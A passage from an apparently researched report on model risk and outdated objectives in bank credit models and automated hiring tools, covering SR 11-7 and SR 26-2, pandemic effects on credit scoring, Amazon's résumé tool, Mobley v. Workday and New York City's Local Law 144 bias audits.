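The two sides also differ over how much pressure regulators should apply. SR 11-7 was never formally binding, but its references to supervisory expectations left banks unsure what would happen if they ignored it, according to *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The agencies have now removed most of that doubt. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism. Regulators can still act if poor management of models breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe, but they have given up the milder option of telling a bank, before any damage appeared, that it had neglected its reviews.

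In the autumn of 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, objected to this approach more generally. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that she urged the agencies to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. Her main concern was cyberattacks that use AI, rather than outdated models.

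The agencies said they excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance because the technology is new and changing quickly. Nichols thought the exclusion would help banks innovate, while an American Banker opinion article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complained that it left bankers to work out the risks for themselves. The agencies still expect banks to apply their general risk controls to these systems. But fast change is an odd reason to leave a system out of guidance on review, because it is a reason to review the system more often.

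In April 2026 the agencies promised to ask the public "in the near future" for information on banks' use of AI. They had made a similar request in 2021, in the CFPB's *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which five agencies issued together. On 9 July, the consultancy CRA (2026) still described the new request as planned. Late in the year, the FDIC asked for comments on a different subject, its examinations of banks' information technology. That request covers agentic AI mainly as a matter of security and safe experimentation, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

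The OCC and Federal Reserve are already asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, according to CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a June report based on unnamed sources. They reportedly also ask about vendors, human oversight and "kill switches", and want to ensure that systems do only what the bank intended. State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group published its own questions for examiners in September, as Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

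Regulators may also loosen their guidance on vendors. In a proposal open for comment until 16 November 2026, they argued that banks had applied the 2023 guidance too broadly. According to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*, the proposal would let banks match their checks on a supplier to the risk they reasonably think it poses. Smaller banks, which often buy their models, would have more discretion in how they check both the model and its vendor.

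### Harm to the bank and harm to applicants

SR 11-7 defined model risk as the potential for adverse consequences from decisions based on incorrect or misused models. Its examples were financial loss, poor business decisions and damage to a bank's reputation. SR 26-2 narrows the definition to "adverse financial consequences". Under either version, a bank has a clear reason to care about harm to an applicant only if it also hurts the bank. Such harm could hurt the bank by damaging its reputation, but the Federal Reserve dropped reputational risk from its examinations in June 2025, according to a note on its *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011).

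A bank's outcomes analysis could miss harm to customers. In an invented example, a credit card company uses a model to choose 1,000 customers for higher credit limits. The model predicts that each will bring in an average of $400 in interest and fees and cost $100 in unpaid debt, for a profit of $300. A year later the actual average profit is $290, close enough for the model to pass its outcomes analysis. But 300 of the customers now make only the minimum payment and can't get out of debt. The company counts them as successes because they pay a lot of interest.

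A validator who checked the model against its stated purpose would find nothing wrong, because the fault is in the objective. SR 11-7's warning about users also applies, because managers have little reason to question a model that is making money.

A bank's model can also wrongly reject a group of reliable applicants. The bank learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the people it rejected would have, so outcomes analysis does not detect the mistake. The bank loses some profit without knowing it, and the applicants may have to borrow elsewhere at a higher price.

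A lawful objective can still serve a bank's customers badly, and the bank's model reviews probably won't catch this. Bank supervisors reasonably concentrate on keeping banks sound, while other laws protect customers. Examiners use consumer protection law alongside the model guidance, and fair-lending law forbids discrimination. In April 2026, the OCC also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring, including an appendix that covered both compliance and safety.

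### What the pandemic did to credit models

The pandemic put unusual strain on credit models because unemployment soared while missed payments fell. The US government sent people money, increased unemployment benefits, paused federal student loan payments and offered mortgage forbearance, which let borrowers put off payments. Card companies also offered relief. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found in its *Consumer Credit Card Market Report* (2021) that late payments and the share of delinquent card accounts had reached record lows.

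Some of this improvement was real, because people used the money to pay their debts, but some came from the way lenders recorded relief. Insurance Journal's *Fed Warns Credit Scores ‘May Lose Some Power’ After Covid* (2021) describes a Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis which found that scores rose by an average of 14 points among mortgage borrowers in forbearance and 7 points among others. Borrowers in forbearance could stop paying, but their credit reports looked as if they had continued. According to CU Times (2021), the credit bureau TransUnion found that 58% of the 32.4 million people who joined hardship programmes between April and September 2020 had a higher score at the end of September than at the end of March.

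Payment relief therefore changed what the target variable meant. Suppose a model predicts that 60 of a bank's 1,000 borrowers will miss payments. Sixty do stop paying, but 40 of them have forbearance, so the bank records only 20 as late. The model appears to have predicted three times as many missed payments as the bank recorded. Even a careful monitoring team might recalibrate it to match the records, which would make it less accurate if relief ended and 60 borrowers missed payments again.

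The OCC's *Semiannual Risk Perspective* (2020), published that autumn, warned that assistance had "suppressed past-due levels" while unemployment remained high. SR 11-7 also gave banks reasons to look for this problem, since it asked them to check that their data were still relevant and warned that estimates of risk can become too optimistic in good times.

Later evidence suggests that higher scores did overstate some people's financial health. The St. Louis Fed's *The Role of Credit Scores in the Recent Rise in Credit Card Delinquency* (2023) reports a high rate of card delinquency among people whose scores had improved. It calls this suggestive evidence that people whose scores rose during the pandemic differed financially from those whose scores had risen in the past. Other things changed after 2021, so the pattern does not show how much of the later delinquency came from misleading scores.

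The Bank of England surveyed banks about their models in August 2020. It received 32 responses and reported results for 26 banks, which held about 88% of UK bank assets (*How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models used by UK banks?*, 2021). Around 35% of them, or about nine banks, said the pandemic had made their machine-learning models perform worse. The survey covered models for many purposes, including fraud detection and customer service, and did not measure how much damage the poorer performance caused.

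*The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science in UK banking* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) describes the same survey in more detail. It attributes the decline to changes such as rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance, which meant banks had to recalibrate their models. Only 16% of banks reported more money or staff for existing machine-learning and data science work, and a similar number reported less. Smaller banks turned more to outside suppliers, whose models can be harder to understand and monitor. The Bank of England concluded that banks needed more continuous monitoring and validation.

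US card companies became more cautious about whom they accepted. The stricter criteria fell mostly on potential new customers, according to American Banker's *Card issuers resisted slashing credit limits during pandemic*, a report on the CFPB's findings. Existing customers were little affected, because account closures and cuts to credit limits stayed stable. Caution made sense for lenders that could no longer trust their usual signals. But it made credit harder to get for people who had just lost a job and needed it for the first time, and a model review focused on the bank's losses would not have measured that harm.

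One lending objective did change quickly. To get money to small businesses fast, the UK government guaranteed 100% of each Bounce Back Loan and let them borrow without any assessment of their creditworthiness, so borrowers no longer had to show they were likely to repay. Ministers made that change as a matter of economic policy. Bholat and colleagues report that banks then turned to machine learning to identify which of their loans were most at risk.

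## Hiring tools trained on past hires and the rules on outdated validity evidence

Employers rarely have as clear a measure of how their staff turned out as a bank has of which borrowers repaid. But they do have records of who applied and whom they hired, and it is tempting to train a hiring tool on them. The best-known example is Amazon's attempt to build a tool that learned from its old job applications.

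### Amazon's résumé-scoring tool

Starting in 2014, a team at Amazon built software that rated job applicants' résumés from one to five stars. Dastin (2018) described the project for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, citing five anonymous sources who knew about it. The team, which grew to about a dozen people in Edinburgh, made 500 models for specific kinds of jobs and locations. It trained them on résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, most of them from men.

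By 2015 the company had realised that the models were not scoring candidates for software and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. They marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". They gave little weight to skills that most applicants listed, such as writing code. This makes statistical sense, because a skill that nearly everyone lists does little to distinguish applicants, but it gave incidental wording more influence on the scores. The models favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés.

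Amazon edited the programs to ignore the terms it had found, but the models could still have discriminated in other ways. A more basic fault was that the tool often recommended unqualified people, almost at random. Executives lost hope, and the company disbanded the team by the start of 2017. It kept a much reduced version of the tool for chores such as removing duplicate profiles, and one source said a new team was trying again with a focus on diversity.

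Amazon confirmed very little of this. It declined to comment on the tool's problems and said its recruiters had never used the tool "to evaluate candidates". The anonymous sources said recruiters had looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone, and Amazon did not dispute that they had looked. Neither account shows that anyone missed out on a job because of the tool.

Dastin does not report how Amazon discovered the bias, or exactly what outcome the models predicted. The only fix he describes was a change to the words the models could use. There is no sign that the team tried a different target variable before the company gave up. In *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, Rachel Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, argues that the approach itself was the problem, because a tool that looks for résumés like those in its training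 data is almost certain to reproduce the existing workforce.

### What a record of past hires contains

A past hire reflects both the interviewers' opinion of the applicant and the job as it was that year. Suppose a retailer trains a model on the store managers it hired over the past ten years. Most had worked on a shop floor, because the job used to consist of running one. If managers now spend most of their time on online orders, resemblance to past hires is an outdated target. If the old interviewers also preferred people from their own universities, the model will reproduce that preference too, though perhaps nobody ever defended it.

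Some training targets make this worse. Vendors commonly train a model to predict whether a recruiter would interview someone, or to predict hiring while counting everyone who wasn't interviewed as a failure. Suppose 100 career changers and 100 conventional applicants apply for jobs. Recruiters interview 5 career changers and hire 1, and they interview 50 conventional applicants and hire 10. In both groups, 20% of the people interviewed are hired. But if the applicants who weren't interviewed also count as failures, the success rates become 1% and 10%, and conventional applicants look ten times better because recruiters interviewed ten times as many of them.

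### A test of three ways to choose interviewees

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, avoided this mistake by training their models only on interviewed applicants. They wanted to know whether a model would do better if it was designed to seek out applicants about whom there was little evidence. They used 88,666 applications that a large US company received between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on their résumés alone. Even so, about 90% of interviews did not lead to a hire, and each interview took skilled staff away from other work.

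The target variable was whether an applicant would receive and accept a job offer after an interview. The researchers trained their models on the 2,617 people the company interviewed in 2016 and 2017. They used the models to choose interviewees from the 39,947 applications that came in from January 2018, and compared those choices with the recruiters'.

Firms commonly train a model once and leave it unchanged. To give the conventional approach a better chance of performing well, Li and colleagues built a model that they retrained after every 100 applicants on the results of the people it had chosen. It always chose the applicants who, on the evidence so far, looked most likely to get the job.

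They retrained the exploring model in the same way but added a bonus for unfamiliar applicants:

score = predicted chance of a hire + 1.96 × B.

B measures how unusual an applicant is compared with the training data. For a single characteristic x with average x̄, it is

B = |x − x̄| / √S,

where S is the sum of (x − x̄)² over everyone in the training data.

Suppose a firm has interviewed 10,000 people, of whom 200 studied theatre, and let x be 1 for theatre graduates and 0 for everyone else. Then x̄ is 0.02 and S is 196, so a theatre graduate has B = 0.98/14 = 0.07 and a bonus of about 0.14. Other applicants get almost no bonus. A theatre graduate with a predicted 10% chance scores 0.24 and ranks above someone else with a 20% chance. If 2,000 of the 10,000 had studied theatre, the bonus would be only about 0.04, and the theatre graduate would rank below the other applicant. The bonus shrinks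 as the firm interviews more people from a group, so the group keeps being selected only if its members do well.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Hired after interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Updating model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% (estimate) |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 38% | 27% (estimate) |

Both models chose applicants who were much more likely to get the job than those the recruiters chose. About 13% of all applicants were Black or Hispanic. The updating model selected far fewer of them for interviews than the recruiters had, while the exploring model selected far more. The exploring model also reduced the Asian share of interviewees from 57% to 43%.

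The exploring model's inputs included applicants' race and sex, which are legally risky for an employer to use. When the researchers removed them, the Black and Hispanic share fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure, and the Asian share rose to 63%. Setting a quota for the updating model made the interviewees about as diverse as the applicants, but only about 10% of those interviewees would have got the job.

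### How far to trust the estimates

The 32% and 27% are estimates because the company never interviewed many of the applicants the models chose. Li and colleagues inferred how those applicants would have done from similar ones who got an interview. The estimates are misleading if recruiters rejected weak applicants because of something missing from the data.

The researchers had good reasons to doubt that. Recruiters never met the applicants and saw little beyond a standardised form. The company also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If the strict recruiters had been spotting hidden weaknesses, the few applicants they let through should have got jobs more often than those the lenient recruiters let through, but they did not.

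Another comparison used only applicants the company had interviewed, because their results were known. Of the applicants that only the updating model ranked in the top half, 16.7% got the job, compared with 7.5% of those that only a model of the recruiters' preferences ranked that high. The exploring model had a similar advantage.

Nobody ran either model live, which limited what the models could learn. In the researchers' example, if the exploring model picked 50 theatre graduates but recruiters had interviewed only five of them, it would learn only from those five. Neither model visibly improved over the 16 months. The updating model's choices seemed to get worse until they were no better than the exploring model's, but the figures were too noisy to be sure. Li and colleagues also ran simulations in which applicants' chances changed over time, and found that exploring models learned about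 the changes more effectively.

Their results suggest that retraining is a poor substitute for looking at unfamiliar candidates. Suppose a firm has interviewed five career changers and hired none of them, although 20% of career changers would succeed. This happens by bad luck about a third of the time, since 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. If the model then ranks career changers last, the firm will never interview another one. Even if it retrains the model every week, the new results will not include any career changers, so they cannot correct the mistake.

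Exploration corrects mistakes about applicants but not about the job. The study counts an applicant as good if the company would hire them, whatever criteria the company uses. If interviewers change their standards as the job changes, the results change too, and either model can adjust. If interviewers keep asking for skills the job no longer needs, both models will get better at finding people with those skills.

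The company could hardly check for this, since it had performance ratings for only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data. In the small samples available, people with higher model scores tended to do slightly better at work, though many of the correlations could be due to chance. The people recruiters were most likely to interview tended to get worse ratings.

### What a validity study is

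An employer needs a validity study to find out whether a hiring tool picks people who can do the job. In a criterion-related study, researchers compare people's scores with a measure of their work, called the criterion. Another kind of study shows that a test is a fair sample of the work, as a typing test is for a typist.

For example, a delivery company might give 200 applicants a map-reading test and hire them all regardless of their scores. A year later, 70 of the 100 highest scorers usually deliver on time, compared with 45 of the other 100. That is good evidence that the test helps predict who will deliver on time. Ten years later, every van has satellite navigation, and the same comparison gives 62 and 60. Applicants' scores may not have changed, but the company no longer has a reason to use the test.

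Such a study takes time and a fair number of employees, so small employers may not be able to do one. Its value also depends on the criterion it uses. If a vendor validates its tool by showing that an employer tends to hire high scorers, the study measures agreement with the employer's recruiters but does not show whether they choose well.

### When the evidence is out of date

The main US rules on these studies date from 1978, when the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* to prevent discrimination. If a test or other procedure has an adverse impact, meaning that it selects people of one race, sex or ethnic group at a substantially lower rate than another, the employer has to justify it, usually with a validity study. The guidelines therefore give an employer no reason to do one for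 a tool that is badly out of date but rejects every group at the same rate.

As part of the study, the employer should look for other suitable procedures with less adverse impact. According to the eCFR, the online federal code, an employer that has made a reasonable effort to do this and has shown that its procedure is valid may keep using it until "it should reasonably be reviewed for currency".

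There are "no absolutes" in deciding whether a validity study is out of date, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2000). The employer should consider all the circumstances, including how it validated the selection procedure and changes in "the relevant labor market and the job".

A change in the labour market affects who applies. If almost every applicant can now use a spreadsheet, a spreadsheet test no longer separates strong candidates from weak ones. A change in the job is more serious, because it can make the old measure of good work wrong as well. The agencies mentioned the job, so they came closer to asking for a review of the objective than the bank regulators did when they asked whether a model was "working as intended".

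But the Guidelines set no date for review, whereas the bank regulators did, at least until 2026. The Guidelines also give no measured threshold and assign nobody to watch for changes. An employer that never re-examines a job will not notice that its study is out of date, and the question may come up only when a rejected applicant sues. This is a particular weakness for tools like Amazon's, because a model trained on ten years of résumés relies on some evidence that is already ten years old when the model is first used.

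### Whether the Guidelines still apply

In early December 2026 the Guidelines still applied to private employers, but probably not for much longer. Three federal agencies had acted against them that summer, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). In June the Justice Department issued a legal opinion that the Guidelines rest partly on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. The Office of Personnel Management then removed them from federal hiring rules, effective 31 July, and the Labor Department removed its copy, which covered federal contractors, effective 26 October.

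On 16 October the EEOC sent the White House a final rule that would withdraw the "interpretive" parts of its own copy of the rules, the copy that matters most to private employers. Those parts probably include the advice on validating tests. The EEOC scheduled the withdrawal to take effect in January 2027.

The Justice Department's opinion would also make it harder to challenge an old test. It treats common procedures such as aptitude tests as job-related unless someone shows otherwise, and would require applicants to identify an equally effective alternative with less unequal results. The opinion is the executive branch's view of the law, not a court's. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against job discrimination, still allows disparate impact claims, in which applicants challenge a procedure for its unequal effects without proving intent.

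The EEOC enforces Title VII against private employers, but the federal government has largely stopped bringing disparate impact cases. The agency will probably keep leaving them to private plaintiffs, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Criminal Background Check Guidance* (2026). An employer with an outdated validity study therefore faces more legal risk from rejected applicants than from the EEOC.

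A separate EEOC proposal, which has not yet gone out for public comment, may matter more in the long run. It would end employers' duty to keep records of validity studies and data on how different groups fare. Without those records, a later reviewer could not tell why an employer adopted a test or whether those reasons still held.

### What the courts have decided about Workday

Many employers buy their hiring tools, and the most important US case about the sellers' responsibility is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, sued the software company Workday in 2023, arguing that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. He said he had applied for 80 to 100 jobs through its software and employers had rejected him every time.

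The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Before the next hearing, Judge Rita Lin sent both sides a list of questions, *Notice of Questions* (Lin, 2024). She asked whether Mobley had alleged enough to show that the tools "actively participate in the decisionmaking process", or whether they merely automated criteria that employers had set, which is close to asking who is responsible for the tools' objective.

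In July 2024 Lin rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency but let Mobley argue that it was an agent of the employers. Federal discrimination law includes "any agent of" an employer in its definition of an employer (JD Supra, *OFCCP Week In Review*, 2024). Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated their traditional functions to Workday and its tools (Mondaq, *Job Applicants Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). In this court's view, a vendor can therefore be directly liable if it does part of the employer's job of choosing people. Lin did not decide whether Workday had done so.

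Later rulings have widened the case without settling that question. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed older applicants to join an age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have. In June 2026 she let most of an expanded complaint proceed, including claims under California law by people who live elsewhere. The plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designed, trained and ran the tools from California, as Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2026) explains. Lin also kept a claim that the software screens people out through proxies such as employment gaps, which could count against people who have been ill, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*.

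In September the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger groups of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked Lin to break up the age group. The hearing on the larger groups is due in March 2027, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi*. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate.

### Who owns the objective of a tool that an employer buys

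The plaintiffs and Workday describe the tools very differently. According to Duane Morris, the plaintiffs contend that the tools learn from past hiring data and apply the same screening logic at every employer. If they are right, Workday has in effect chosen one target variable for hundreds of employers, and few of them may have examined it.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions" in dispute. One of the three features in question compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and the third finds past applicants who might suit a new vacancy. Workday says two companies built them with different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to set them up. It also says most customers have never used the résumé comparison.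 On this account, every employer has its own objective and should review it.

Workday told ITPro that its customers keep "full control" of their hiring. They may well have full control of the final decision, including whether to ignore a score, but that doesn't give them control over what the score measures. An employer can rewrite a job posting or switch a feature off. It normally cannot change the vendor's training data or the outcome the model predicts. The vendor can change both, but it does not decide what the employer wants from its staff.

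Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* (2016), an employer may rely on a validity study by a test's publisher but remains responsible for using the test. *Mobley* could make the vendor responsible as well. That would give vendors a stronger reason to check their tools for discrimination, but it might also make them wary of advising employers on what to look for in applicants, since a vendor that helps set the criteria looks more like a participant in the decision.

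Neither rule requires anyone to check whether the tool still suits the job. New York City requires yearly bias audits of hiring tools, but a tool can treat every group alike and still select for the wrong skills. To notice that, someone has to know both how the job has changed, which the employer usually knows, and what data the model was trained on, which the vendor usually knows.

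## New York City's yearly bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers in the city from using certain hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. This deadline is much firmer than anything in the federal Guidelines, which leave employers to notice for themselves that a validity study is out of date, but the review the city requires is narrower.

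### Which tools the law covers

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, classify or recommend people for a job or promotion. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023), the rule implementing the law, took effect on 5 July 2023 after two delays.

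The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" a person's judgement. Under the rule, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. The rule also excludes formulas whose inputs and weights people chose entirely by hand.

Suppose two employers buy the same tool and combine its score with marks for an interview and a work sample. The first gives the tool's score 40% of the total and the other two marks 30% each, so the tool meets the test of weight and the law applies. The second gives each a third, so the law does not apply, although the tool's score may still decide who gets the job. Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that an applicant could meet the same tool at two employers and be protected by an audit at only one. Each employer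 judges for itself whether its tool meets the test, and the law gives applicants no formal way to challenge that judgement.

### What an employer has to do

The auditor must be independent, which rules out anyone who helped develop, sell or use the tool, or who has a significant financial interest in the employer or the vendor. Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website. The summary gives the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and each group's results. The employer must keep it there until six months after last using the tool.

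At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. A notice on the careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation, so a full year could cost about half a million dollars.

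### The impact ratio

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the highest group's selection rate.

Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply for a job, and the tool puts forward 60 women (30%) and 80 men (40%). The impact ratio for women is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. Auditors calculate these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Asian women.

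US agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. New York's Local Law 144 takes the ratio from the federal Guidelines, but it sets no minimum and doesn't require employers to justify a low ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.30, must publish the figure but may then keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

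When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) calls this unrealistic because employers set their own cutoffs. In an invented example, 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the published ratio is 1.00. The employer then interviews the 20 highest scorers, 15 men and 5 women. At that cutoff, the ratio is 0.05/0.15, or 0.33.

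### What auditors do not have to check

The rule illustrates the calculation with an employer that scores applicants for "culture fit". 64.2% of Hispanic applicants and 37.5% of white applicants score above the median, which gives white applicants a ratio of 0.58. The rule does not require the auditor to find out what the employer means by culture fit, how the tool measures it, or whether people who fit the culture do better work.

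A tool that ignored applications and picked people at random would do very well in this kind of audit, because over many applicants it would select every group at about the same rate. A tool that scored a delivery company's applicants on map-reading could also get a ratio of 1.00 every year, long after satellite navigation had made the skill useless to the company. Auditors may go beyond the required calculations, but the law doesn't oblige them to check whether a tool predicts good work or whether the job has changed.

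The notice to applicants is a little more closely related to the tool's objective, because someone at the company has to find out which characteristics the tool assesses to write it properly. That person does not have to explain why the company wants those characteristics, and can reuse last year's wording.

The rules also give auditors a lot of freedom in answering the narrow question they are set. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors can leave out data from particular periods as long as they disclose the omission. Auditors also largely decide how to gain access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

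### The search for audits

In the autumn of 2023, a few months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits, as if they were applying for jobs. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each website. After checking the students' findings, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City.

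The sample consisted mainly of companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops, restaurants or small firms. Before drawing the sample, the researchers had also added to their list employers already known to have posted audits, so the true share of employers with an audit online was probably below the 5% they found.

Wright and colleagues describe the other 95% as "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one. They list seven possible explanations for a missing audit, only some of which would breach the city's rule, and they do not conclude that these employers broke the law.

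| Why an outsider finds no audit or notice | Would this break the law? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| The employer does not know about the law | Yes, if the law covers its tool |
| The employer has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if that decision is wrong |
| The employer is still looking or waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
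| The employer has had an audit but keeps the results private | Yes, if it uses the tool |
| The employer sends its notices by email or post | No |
| The employer has posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, since they must be "clear and conspicuous" |

The researchers wrote to employers to check their findings, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but avoided using them for jobs in New York in order to comply. A search of that company's website would have found no audit, the same result as for a company that ignored the law.

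There is some evidence that employers hold back bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. But Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*, and auditors among them thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level. Several auditors also had clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold a low ratio. It does not break Local Law 144, but a rejected applicant could use it in a discrimination lawsuit, which might cost far more than the city's fines. The auditors' accounts are impressions from people in a new trade, and nobody has checked them against the unpublished audits.

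### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find. By early November 2024 they had 44 reports, which covered 116 audits of particular tools and jobs. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This conflicts less with the earlier count than it seems to, because each audit contains many ratios and needs only one below 0.8 to be included in the 53%.

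In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, which made the ratios hard to trust. Suppose a tool selected 20 of the 40 applicants known to belong to one group, a rate of 50%, and the highest group's rate was 55%. The published ratio would be 0.91. If the tool also assessed ten people of unknown race, and all ten belonged to the first group, that group's true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, and its ratio anywhere from 0.73 to 1.09.

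Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could in principle have been below 0.8. They accept that the unknown applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed that those applicants resembled the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

Some audits had little connection with real hiring. The rule lets auditors use test data when there are too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports used test data. In at least one case, the auditor made up applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the results contained no information about the tool.

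The researchers found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports they had from 2023. Some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools, in which case they needed no new audit. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to rely on data from the same period as the 2023 reports, and so to add no new evidence. The reports also did not give the tools' version numbers, which made it difficult to tell whether a change in the results came from the tool or from the applicants.

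In 62% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not identify which job the employer used the tool for. The law does not require that information, but without it readers cannot judge whether the tool still suits the job.

### The State Comptroller's audit

The New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, examined how well the city had enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. In a report published on 2 December 2025, the Comptroller called the enforcement ineffective. Timko and Schmidt describe the Comptroller's methods in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Both work for DCI Consulting, which carries out bias audits for employers and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

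The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the city's procedures, and made test calls to 311, the city's line for questions and complaints. They also repeated the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's review of 32 companies. The department had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible breaches involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted their results.

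All 32 companies had published an audit, and their names came from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. Because both teams looked at the same companies, the comparison is strong evidence that the department's checks were superficial, but it doesn't cover employers that had published no audit.

The department had better methods for deciding whether a company had broken the law, but its staff had not used their own "Enforcement Workbook" or consulted the city's technology office, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They also did not routinely check whether companies had renewed their audits, or even record when the audits were due, although the due date was the law's main trigger for a new audit.

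The department relied mostly on complaints and received only two about hiring tools in the whole period (Hoodline, 2026). The low number was partly due to the complaints system. Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls never reached the department, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. But if real complaints had been lost at the same rate, people would have made only about eight. The larger problem is probably that rejected applicants seldom know that a tool has scored them, let alone whether the law covers it.

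### The city's response and what changed in 2026

Some months earlier, Vilda Vera Mayuga, who then ran the department, had told the City Council that it was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new money to enforce the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She said the department had received few complaints and was taking an "education-first approach".

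The department told the Comptroller there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though two complaints and one cursory review could hardly have produced any. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Among other things, it promised to direct complaints properly, consult the technology office, ask companies to demonstrate their tools, and check whether they renew their audits each year.

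The department rejected recommendations to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding unreported breaches, and to investigate fully the 17 that the Comptroller's staff had identified. Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give the department no power to look for breaches, but the Comptroller concluded that it had this power and rarely used it. Without these changes, the department would still hear mostly about employers that had already published something.

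The law's requirements did not change in 2026. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) listed the same duties in August, and the rules the department proposed that autumn concerned hidden fees and chatbots. But the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has given it more money and staff. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, names algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

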